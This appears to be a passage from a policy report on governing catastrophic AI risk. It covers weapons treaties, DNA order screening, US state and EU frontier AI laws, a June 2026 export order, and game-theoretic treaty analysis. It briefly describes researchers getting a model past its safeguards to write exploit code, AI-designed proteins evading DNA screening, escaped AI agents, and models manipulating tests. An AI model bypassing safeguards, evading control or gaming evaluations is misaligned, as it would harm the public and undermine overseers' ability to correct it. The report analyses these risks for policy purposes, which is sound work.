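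There is no clear public record that the government has completed the new strategy or held the exercise. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a national risk register for infrastructure and a move from all-hazards planning to a "risk-informed approach". FEMA's capacity is also in doubt. GAO, Congress's auditor, put FEMA's disaster workforce on its list of high-risk problems in February 2025, and more staff have since left through voluntary reduction programmes.

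FEMA might not have clear legal authority to act either. The main disaster law, the Stafford Act, defines a "major disaster" as a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. A cyberattack that only switched off computers would fit this definition poorly, although the president could declare an "emergency", which usually brings less aid. FEMA can also support other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* cites a congressional count of eleven such deployments in 2022 and 2023.

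### The Biological Weapons Convention

Suppose a man with some training in biology wants to start an epidemic. He downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and asks it for help.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers an organism designed by AI that appears on no official list. The treaty binds states rather than individuals, so Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent such activity on its territory. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, also requires every UN member to outlaw biological weapons work by individuals and groups. Someone who uses AI to develop a biological weapon is therefore breaking the law in any country that has met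 these obligations, but the authorities can enforce that law only if they detect the work.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The danger from governments is real, since the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after ratifying the treaty. Verification is difficult because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. AI could make verification harder still by moving more design work onto computers, where inspectors would see less of it.

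A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, but any permanent member of the council can veto an investigation. The UN secretary-general can investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but this helps only after an attack. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the convention. Such a system would need reliable data from laboratories, which the convention does not oblige any government to provide.

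Even good inspections would probably miss one man in a rented laboratory. To stop him, governments need controls on what he buys.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many companies make DNA to order. Screening gives them a chance to notice that a customer is trying to build something dangerous:

1. The company compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order it.
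3. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it refuses the order and can alert the authorities.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that governments should match open-weight releases with investment in society's preparedness. Screening is a good example because it works no matter which model someone used, even if the model's safeguards are gone.

Suppliers' screening of synthetic DNA orders can also fail. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, but the result showed how easily a buyer could avoid detection. Suppliers could make evasion harder by sharing information about suspicious customers and orders.

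AI can also redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar to the software that screens DNA orders. A Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software had missed many such redesigns. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening orders doesn't stop someone from taking a pathogen from nature, and buyers could avoid it by making DNA on small machines in their own laboratories, unless those machines also screen what they make.

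Governments have taken different approaches:

| Place | Measure | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 framework for screening orders and customers | A condition of federal research funding; it does not cover every private buyer |
| United Kingdom | October 2024 guidance for suppliers and users | Voluntary |
| European Union | December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act with duties for sellers | None until the European Parliament and member states adopt it |
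| China | 2021 Biosecurity Law, with controls on listed equipment and biological agents | Binding; buyers must register listed items, and individuals may not buy or own them |

In May 2025, soon after the American framework appeared, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan that July still supported screening and called for suppliers to share data about potentially malicious customers.

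Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily through an industry consortium, but this protects the public only until a determined buyer finds a supplier that doesn't screen. A binding rule would be fairer to careful companies, which now pay for screening while careless ones don't. It would work best if major markets applied it to imports as well as domestic sales.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

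The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Member states declare certain chemicals and facilities, and the OPCW checks them. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of another member at short notice, though none has ever done so.

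The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including new ones designed by AI. But routine declarations and inspections depend largely on lists of known chemicals, so a new compound could be illegal as a weapon and still escape routine checks. In 2022, researchers at an American drug-discovery company reported that their AI model had proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and compounds that appeared to be new. The researchers made none of the molecules, and many might be impossible to produce. Member states can update the lists, as they did in 2019 after the Novichok poisonings in England, but that update took more than a year and a half.

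The OPCW has studied AI as both a danger and a tool. It held a conference on the subject in Morocco in 2024 and funded research into how AI could support its work. In 2025 its scientific advisers set up a temporary working group on AI. The organisation can advise its members on new risks, but it has no authority to test a frontier model or tell a developer to change one.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

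In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it that year in a similar statement to members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China accepted the principle in the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi. The following month, Congress wrote into a defence law that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

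None of these commitments is a treaty. The American statute has the firmest legal basis, but it states a policy without providing for inspections or penalties, and a later Congress could repeal it. The others are political promises. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, did not join either international statement, and neither did India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a country is keeping a promise about its secret command systems.

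Even if a commitment reserves the launch decision for humans, a president might order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles, with only minutes to question it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of an American attack to be false, partly because it showed so few missiles. A useful commitment would protect officers' ability to question automated warnings, which requires independent sources of information and enough time to consult them. The Western statement comes closer to this because it covers actions that inform the decision as well as those that carry it out.

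### Help after a disaster

If the man in the biological example succeeded, health officials would respond much as they would to a natural outbreak. The World Health Organization's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to supplement the International Health Regulations. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give the organisation rapid access to 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments, at least half of that as a donation. Governments left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, which they must adopt before the agreement can open for signature. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States left the organisation in January 2026, which may leave much of the world's pharmaceutical industry outside the arrangement.

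National preparation may therefore matter more in the short term. Defence Online reports that Britain has committed £1.83 billion to a network of biosecurity centres. Disease surveillance and fast vaccine production are useful whether a virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker who used a chatbot.

The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which UN members adopted in 2015, covers technological and other human-made hazards as well as natural ones. An AI-caused failure of water and electricity supplies would fit within it. The framework encourages countries to study their risks, invest in resilience, set up early-warning systems and record their losses. It is voluntary and runs only until 2030, so its main contribution would be a shared method for preparing and rebuilding.

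In 2023, the UN secretary-general proposed an Emergency Platform for disasters that affect many countries and sectors at once. His examples of possible shocks included large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace. The platform would quickly bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and others. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments asked him to develop procedures for such platforms but did not create a standing body. After an AI disaster, a platform could bring a cloud provider and the affected governments together, but it could not order the provider to shut anything down.

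### Is it enough to control the final harm?

Some people argue that governments should regulate dangerous acts and materials rather than AI models. A nerve agent kills in the same way whether its maker learned from a model or a textbook. Controls on chemicals and DNA also work when someone uses a foreign or open-weight model that no domestic AI regulator can reach, and they place few burdens on the millions of people who use the same models for ordinary work. This view fits an earlier forecast in the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* that AI would amplify existing risks more than create wholly new ones.

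For biological and chemical attacks the argument is strong, but it assumes the final controls can handle more attempts. If screening misses 3% of dangerous orders, ten attempts lead to an average of 0.3 dangerous deliveries, and 100 attempts lead to three. Safeguards on models can reduce the number of attempts, so they are worth having even where physical controls are good.

The argument fails for loss of control. An escaped AI agent doesn't need a banned chemical or a special DNA sequence, and the harm it causes could fall under any regime or none. The developer has the best chance of preventing an escape, through isolated test environments, monitoring and a reliable way to shut the agent down. Disaster agencies normally become involved too late to prevent one.

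Cyber events fall somewhere in between. Many countries have computer crime laws and impose security duties on operators of critical infrastructure. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the operators in each sector, which Mengesha presents as a possible model for AI. Governments have also agreed on voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace and on cybercrime treaties, but no international body has powers over cyberweapons comparable to the OPCW's powers over chemical weapons.

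Speed is a further difficulty. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 was available for 78 minutes but disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. An AI agent that spread as quickly could do most of its damage before officials had agreed on how to classify the event. Mengesha argues that having less time to respond makes it unwise to learn mainly from disasters, as the older regimes often did over decades.

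Governments could start by adding a loss-of-control scenario to their risk registers without waiting for a probability estimate. Britain's method would then require a named department to describe a plausible worst case and have outside experts challenge it. The department would also need to work out who could disconnect the affected systems and how quickly.

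## Where do national and international rules agree, and where do they conflict?

The main frontier AI laws in Europe, South Korea and the American states set similar standards for developers, who should assess their models for severe dangers, manage the risks they find and tell the authorities about them. The laws differ more on which models they cover and how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The sharpest conflicts come from national security measures. In June 2026, a US export order led to the worldwide shutdown of two leading AI models, which cut off even America's allies.

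### What the laws have in common

Safety frameworks are the clearest common element. California's SB 53, as enacted, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including risk thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the company's own use of its models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, in the text on the State Senate's website, lists the same ten subjects in the same order. New York amended the act to bring it closer to California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois then used the same basic structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

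The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a safety framework and covers much the same dangers, plus harmful manipulation. All of these regimes except South Korea's set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

A developer can therefore reuse much of its work. Suppose it has run expensive tests to see whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It would not have to repeat them for each government. It can summarise the results in a system card, a public report on the model's abilities and safeguards. California and New York both accept a system card as the transparency report their laws require, as long as it contains the right information. So does Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois also wants the risk summaries in a machine-readable format.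 The developer would send a more detailed model report to the EU AI Office, and its risk assessment to South Korea's science ministry if the model met that country's conditions.

Following federal rules can also satisfy the state laws. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead, but breaking it also breaks California law. New York has a similar provision and requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and independent audits.

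The California and New York provisions don't cover foreign rules, so a developer that sends the EU AI Office a fast and thorough incident report must still file one in California. Technical standards offer another way to align the regimes, because both states require developers to explain how they use international standards.

### Who is covered, and what counts as a catastrophe?

| Place | Training compute | Annual revenue | Start date | Legal definition of the risk |
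|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Above 10^25 FLOP by default; the Commission can designate other models | No minimum | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society; no minimum figure |
| California | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million for the fullest duties | January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
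| New York | Same as California | Same as California | January 2027 | Same as California |
| Illinois | Same as California | Same as California | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Same casualty and damage figures as California |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on how advanced the model is and its effects | No minimum for the safety duties | January 2026; no fines for at least a year | Serious effects on people; no minimum figure |

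The Illinois General Assembly's text contains the state's casualty and damage figures. The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law's compute and revenue thresholds together limit it to perhaps a dozen companies.

The state definitions don't cover all harm above those figures. In California and New York, the model must help someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, evade its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". Suppose a criminal gang directs a model through every step of an attack on a power grid, causing $2 billion in damage. The damage is well above the threshold, but the attack might not count because the gang was overseeing the model. The EU's Code has no such gap, because signatories must assess the risk of cyber offence even when a person directs the model.

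As Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains, all three states also exclude some risks, including those from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already public in a similar form. The second exclusion makes sense for a fact found in a textbook, but a developer could argue that it also covers a model that gathers scattered facts into a usable plan.

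### A worked example with training compute

Engineers estimate the compute for a model's main training run by multiplying its active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. The factor of six comes from about two operations per active parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the model.

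Take one model with 100 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, and another with 500 billion and 60 trillion:

- smaller model: 6 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP
- larger model: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The EU presumes that both models pose systemic risk if they are on its market. Only the larger one exceeds the compute threshold in the three American states and South Korea, and South Korea's duties apply only if the model also meets the other conditions.

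The developer's revenue also affects its duties in California and New York, but not in the EU. If a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue trained the larger model, both states would still require it to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but not to write a safety framework. The EU would apply its full safety duties.

Later training can also change the result, because California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The smaller model would cross their threshold after another 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just over three times the compute of its main run.

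Compute is a poor guide to danger because it measures what went into a model, not what the model can do or who can use it. A specialised biology model could be dangerous after relatively little training, and a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Safeguards also affect how dangerous a model is. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, but gave Fable much stronger safeguards so that the company could offer it to the public.

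Compute still works as a first filter if regulators can correct its errors. The EU can do so by designating individual models. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### The June 2026 access order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

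At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

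The administration and Anthropic still disagree about whether the order was justified. A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable to unlock Mythos's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic said that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix a problem.

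Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

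Anthropic later tested its claim about other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability, including Anthropic's less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government has not published the evidence behind its decision. Officials also had to act before anyone knew whether the bypass would reveal something worse.

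On 26 June, a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. Foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic could use it too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said researchers from the American testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

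Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concern about access by foreign nationals. The legal basis for the Commerce Department's order restricting access is also uncertain. The department relied partly on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence, which applies to specific countries such as China and Russia, but the order restricted people from every country. In three earlier opinions, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

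### How allies reacted

*'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collects responses from European politicians. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed Britain's weak position on high energy costs and the country's "emphasis on safety not opportunity".

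Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* cites reports that the order also affected the institute and America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If so, the order kept out some of the people best able to find further weaknesses.

The G7 met in France five days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the United States' recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He urged the country to share its best models with other democracies and promised more money for French AI in case it did not.

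Independence will be expensive for Europe. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shortly before the shutdown, the European Commission had announced a technology package with a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years, but had not yet explained how to finance all of it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted Europe to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the University of Oxford, argued that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models instead of joining an expensive race.

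The order could also have created a legal conflict with the EU. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand access to models. If the order had still been in force then, Anthropic would have needed an American licence before letting EU officials test Fable, and without one it could not have obeyed both governments.

A published rule would reduce this danger. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could specify which technical abilities concern it and add them to a temporary category of controlled technology. Developers could then test for those abilities before release, and the rule could exempt allied governments' evaluators.

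### Export controls and cooperation with China

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Supporters of the controls argue that they slow China's development of military AI and preserve an American lead, which could give American developers more time for safety work. But the lead improves safety only if developers use the extra time for that work, and competition among American companies pushes them to move faster.

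The controls also add to Chinese distrust of American calls for a pause, and they encourage China to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, the United States will have less influence over Chinese AI and know less about how much computing power Chinese developers have.

The US government has sometimes treated its chip export controls as negotiable rather than as fixed security limits. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Chinese government could reasonably conclude that other restrictions are negotiable too.

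Export controls and safety cooperation can coexist, because warning another country about an escaped agent does not require sending it chips or model weights. Testing models together is harder, because under the reasoning of the June order, an American company that let a Chinese evaluator send questions to a restricted model would be exporting it. The two countries can still compare published test methods, since American export rules generally don't cover publicly available information.

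### Secrecy and test results

Governments want foreign developers to be open about dangerous models but have reasons to keep their own findings secret. A detailed account of how a model bypassed a bank's defences could help a criminal repeat the attack. In June, administration officials reportedly told the American testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Allies may still receive the results privately, but hospitals and smaller governments will not.

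State laws in California and New York also let developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their published documents. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is a fair compromise for the public, but it doesn't help a foreign regulator that needs the missing details.

Incident reports can also fail to reach other countries. California law allows officials to pass them to the federal government, the governor, the legislature and suitable state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. If a developer told California that its AI agent had damaged a hospital network in Toronto, Canada might have to rely on Washington or the developer for a warning. New York's law is more flexible, since its AI office may share reports with "other governmental entities" and can take continuing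 danger into account.

Governments could share the severity of a problem without sharing instructions for exploiting it. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. The current proposal has four criteria:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
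- how easily others could discover it

Sharing a high score could alert a foreign government without revealing the technique. A common scale might also have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Companies shouldn't be the only ones to assign the scores, though, because a low score could let them avoid withdrawing a product.

### Open weights and national control

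American export controls are much better suited to closed models than open ones. The June order could stop a Canadian from sending questions to Fable 5. But if a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the general exemption for published technology would normally apply. A government that restricted only closed models could push foreign users towards open models, which no one can withdraw once they are released.

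The June shutdown made open weights more attractive to other countries, because a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers will not lose it because of a US government decision. Smaller models like those Wachter recommends would also often fall below the 10^26 threshold.

Since no government can recall downloaded copies, countries have more to gain from agreeing on tests before release than on withdrawals afterwards.

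### Rival meetings and organisations

A government that wants to discuss AI risk can go to the UN, the G7, the G20, the AI summits, the Paris Call or China's World AI Cooperation Organization, or join the American-led Pax Silica initiative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the G7 in June that the world needs an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis. Several bodies already do parts of that work, but none has the trust and participation of every country with a frontier developer.

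Overlapping meetings are mostly a nuisance for a large foreign ministry, but a small country may have only a few officials who understand AI, so each new organisation takes them away from work at home. Governments can also choose the meeting that requires the least of them and then claim to be cooperating.

A division between blocs is the more dangerous problem. The network of government testers includes the United States but not China, and neither the United States nor any EU country helped found China's organisation. If each bloc develops its own tests, its evaluators may not recognise the same warning sign in the other bloc's models. American pressure could also weaken the American-led bloc. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral American control of models may encourage allies to depend less on the United States.

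One advantage of having multiple venues is that a country blocking agreement in the G20 can't stop a smaller group from setting up a shared reporting system elsewhere.

### Which differences are dangerous?

Many legal differences only add work. A company can meet both California's and New York's deadlines for incident reports by following New York's, which is shorter. Separate forms, fees and file formats are inconvenient, but companies with more than $500 million in revenue can afford them.

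Conflicting orders are worse, because a company cannot obey both governments if one demands access to a model and the other forbids it. Some dangers also fall outside every relevant law. For example, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP might be very good at designing pathogens, but if its developer kept it off the EU market, none of the laws in the table would impose their safety duties on the developer.

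There is still a good case for some variety in the rules. The EU covers models that fall below the American thresholds. California requires large developers to send regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, an area where the EU Act's reach is disputed. A company subject to both laws therefore faces more scrutiny than it would under either one alone. Governments can also learn by comparing the rules. For example, other states could see whether the independent audits in Illinois uncover problems that California's disclosure rules miss, though federal preemption could end that comparison early.

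If every country adopted the same rule, they would all share its mistakes. For example, if every country had adopted the 10^26 threshold, regulators would have no legal experience with models just below it. But differences between national rules are useful only where they test different ways of preventing harm. Regulators learn nothing useful from incompatible incident forms or from emergency contact lists that leave out other countries.

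## Could governments make and enforce a binding agreement on frontier AI?

Governments know how to write binding treaties, and researchers have drafted one for frontier AI. Enforcing it would be much harder, because countries can't yet reliably check what happens inside each other's data centres. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, also haven't agreed to slow those developers down.

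### Racing and restraint as a game

A simple game can show when a country would have reason to keep such an agreement. Two countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their frontier developers or let them race. The payoffs are illustrative, not estimates. Before counting the risk of catastrophe, each country gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets −1. Each country that races also imposes an expected catastrophe loss of x on both countries, where an expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

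| A's payoff, then B's | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −1 − x, 4 − x |
| A races | 4 − x, −1 − x | 1 − 2x, 1 − 2x |

If B restrains, A does better by restraining when 3 is more than 4 − x, which means x must be above 1. If B races, A does better by restraining when −1 − x is more than 1 − 2x, so x must be above 2. This gives three cases:

- When x is below 1, racing dominates. Each country races whatever the other does, although both would gain from joint restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
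- When x is between 1 and 2, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, because each country does best by matching the other. This is a coordination game.
- When x is above 2, restraint dominates, and neither country needs a treaty to persuade it.

In the middle case, each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose A believes B will show restraint with probability p, and x is 1.5. A then expects 3p − 2.5(1 − p) from restraint and 2.5p − 2(1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better only if p is above 50%. In general, p must exceed 2 − x. If x were 1.2, A would need to be more than 80% confident that B will show restraint.

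Verification can raise that confidence. It can also expose cheating early, so the other country loses less. If early detection improved the payoff for restraining alone from −1 to −0.75, the confidence A needs at x = 1.5 would fall from 50% to 33%.

When x is below 1, confidence that the other country will show restraint isn't enough, and the agreement also needs a penalty for racing. At x = 0.5, racing alone is worth 3.5 to a country and joint restraint is worth 3. A 30% chance of detection and a sanction that subtracts 2 would lower the expected value of racing alone to 2.9, so a country that trusted the other to show restraint would now do the same.

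Shared evidence can change each country's estimate of x. If A thinks x is 0.5 and B thinks it is 1.5, A will race, and B will expect this and race too. Joint tests that convinced both countries that x is 1.5 would make restraint possible. But tests could also show that the danger is smaller than they feared, which would give both more reason to race.

The model leaves out a great deal, including the race between companies inside each country and governments' ability to slow down by degrees and change course later. It doesn't account for the leading country having more to lose from a pause than the one behind, or for third countries, which would suffer the catastrophe without getting a choice. It also treats every racer as equally dangerous, whereas a careful developer might impose a much smaller x than a careless one.

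### What happens when nobody knows where the danger starts

Governments don't know which capability would make a model catastrophic. Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy, where countries may cross a tipping point without knowing where it is. In theory, if countries know where the tipping point is and gain enough by avoiding it, the danger of crossing it can keep them to a treaty without policing, as Scott Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*.

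*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 and could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten at €1 for the group. Every chip bought paid each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost about €15 from a separate fund. With a threshold of 150 chips, an equal share cost each student €6. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

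| Threshold | Loss per player | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | Random, €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Random, 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Random, 100–200 | Random, €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Cooperation broke down when students did not know the threshold that would trigger the catastrophe, but uncertainty about how bad it would be did no harm. Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets, yet at least three-quarters of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, only two groups failed, each because one student broke a pledge.

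*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then examined how much uncertainty groups could tolerate. An extra expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range w chips wide, that chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/w, so it is worth €15/w to the buyer. Buying it makes sense only if w is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. The results of an experiment with 500 students fit this prediction. With a range of 145–155, four of ten groups avoided catastrophe for certain and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140–160, every group failed.

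Early warnings may help, but only if they are precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round version of the game in groups of six. 90% of groups reached $120 when they knew that was the threshold, compared with 30% when they knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. When a warning halfway through the game narrowed the range to $108–132, 70% reached $120, though with ten groups per condition the increase was not statistically significant. With a less precise warning of $84–156, only 40% did.

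Mengesha applies the 2012 result to frontier AI and writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. The experiment supports this claim only for location. This is mildly encouraging, because governments that disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be might still cooperate if they agreed on what would cause it.

That agreement will be hard to reach. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, might first emerge from many weaker agents working together. AGI might then arrive at no clear moment, and tests of single models could miss it. Students playing for a few euros are also only a rough guide to how governments would behave, because governments have intelligence services and can punish each other.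 Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that governments use this power. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining benefited even governments that cared little about ozone.

### Five designs for an agreement

| Design | How it would work | What national law must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | An international body certifies countries with adequate AI rules, and members restrict trade with the rest | An oversight system that meets the standard, and powers to block imports and exports |
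| Inspectorate | International inspectors check what countries declare | Duties on companies to declare facilities, and a right of entry for inspectors |
| Red lines | Agreed warning signs trigger a slowdown or pause | Mandatory tests for those signs, and a power to halt training |
| Training limit | No developer may train a model above an agreed size | Licences for large computing clusters, records of chips, and penalties |
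| Allied club | Members adopt common rules and share models, chips and test results | Compatible safety rules, export controls and protection for shared secrets |

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Member countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialised chips. Each government would enforce its own law, so foreign inspectors would rarely need to enter a private laboratory. International bodies already audit countries' aviation safety and anti-money-laundering controls in a similar way.

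This design copies the Montreal Protocol's best feature, but customs officers would find it harder to identify a car part that an uncertified model helped design than to identify a refrigerator. Trade measures would also work poorly against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A group that excluded American AI would seriously damage its own economy. Certification is therefore more promising for stopping developers from moving to lightly regulated countries than for restraining the United States or China.

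An AI inspectorate could be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert declared nuclear material to weapons. The agency's record is mixed. Iraq hid a weapons programme from it until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002. The agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. An inspectorate would also need domestic legislation, such as the law Congress passed in 1998 on how international chemical weapons inspectors may enter American sites and when they need a warrant.

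*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) offers the most practical version of red lines. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit. Such signs could include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. When the signs appeared, specified work would slow or stop before a model reached the dangerous capability.

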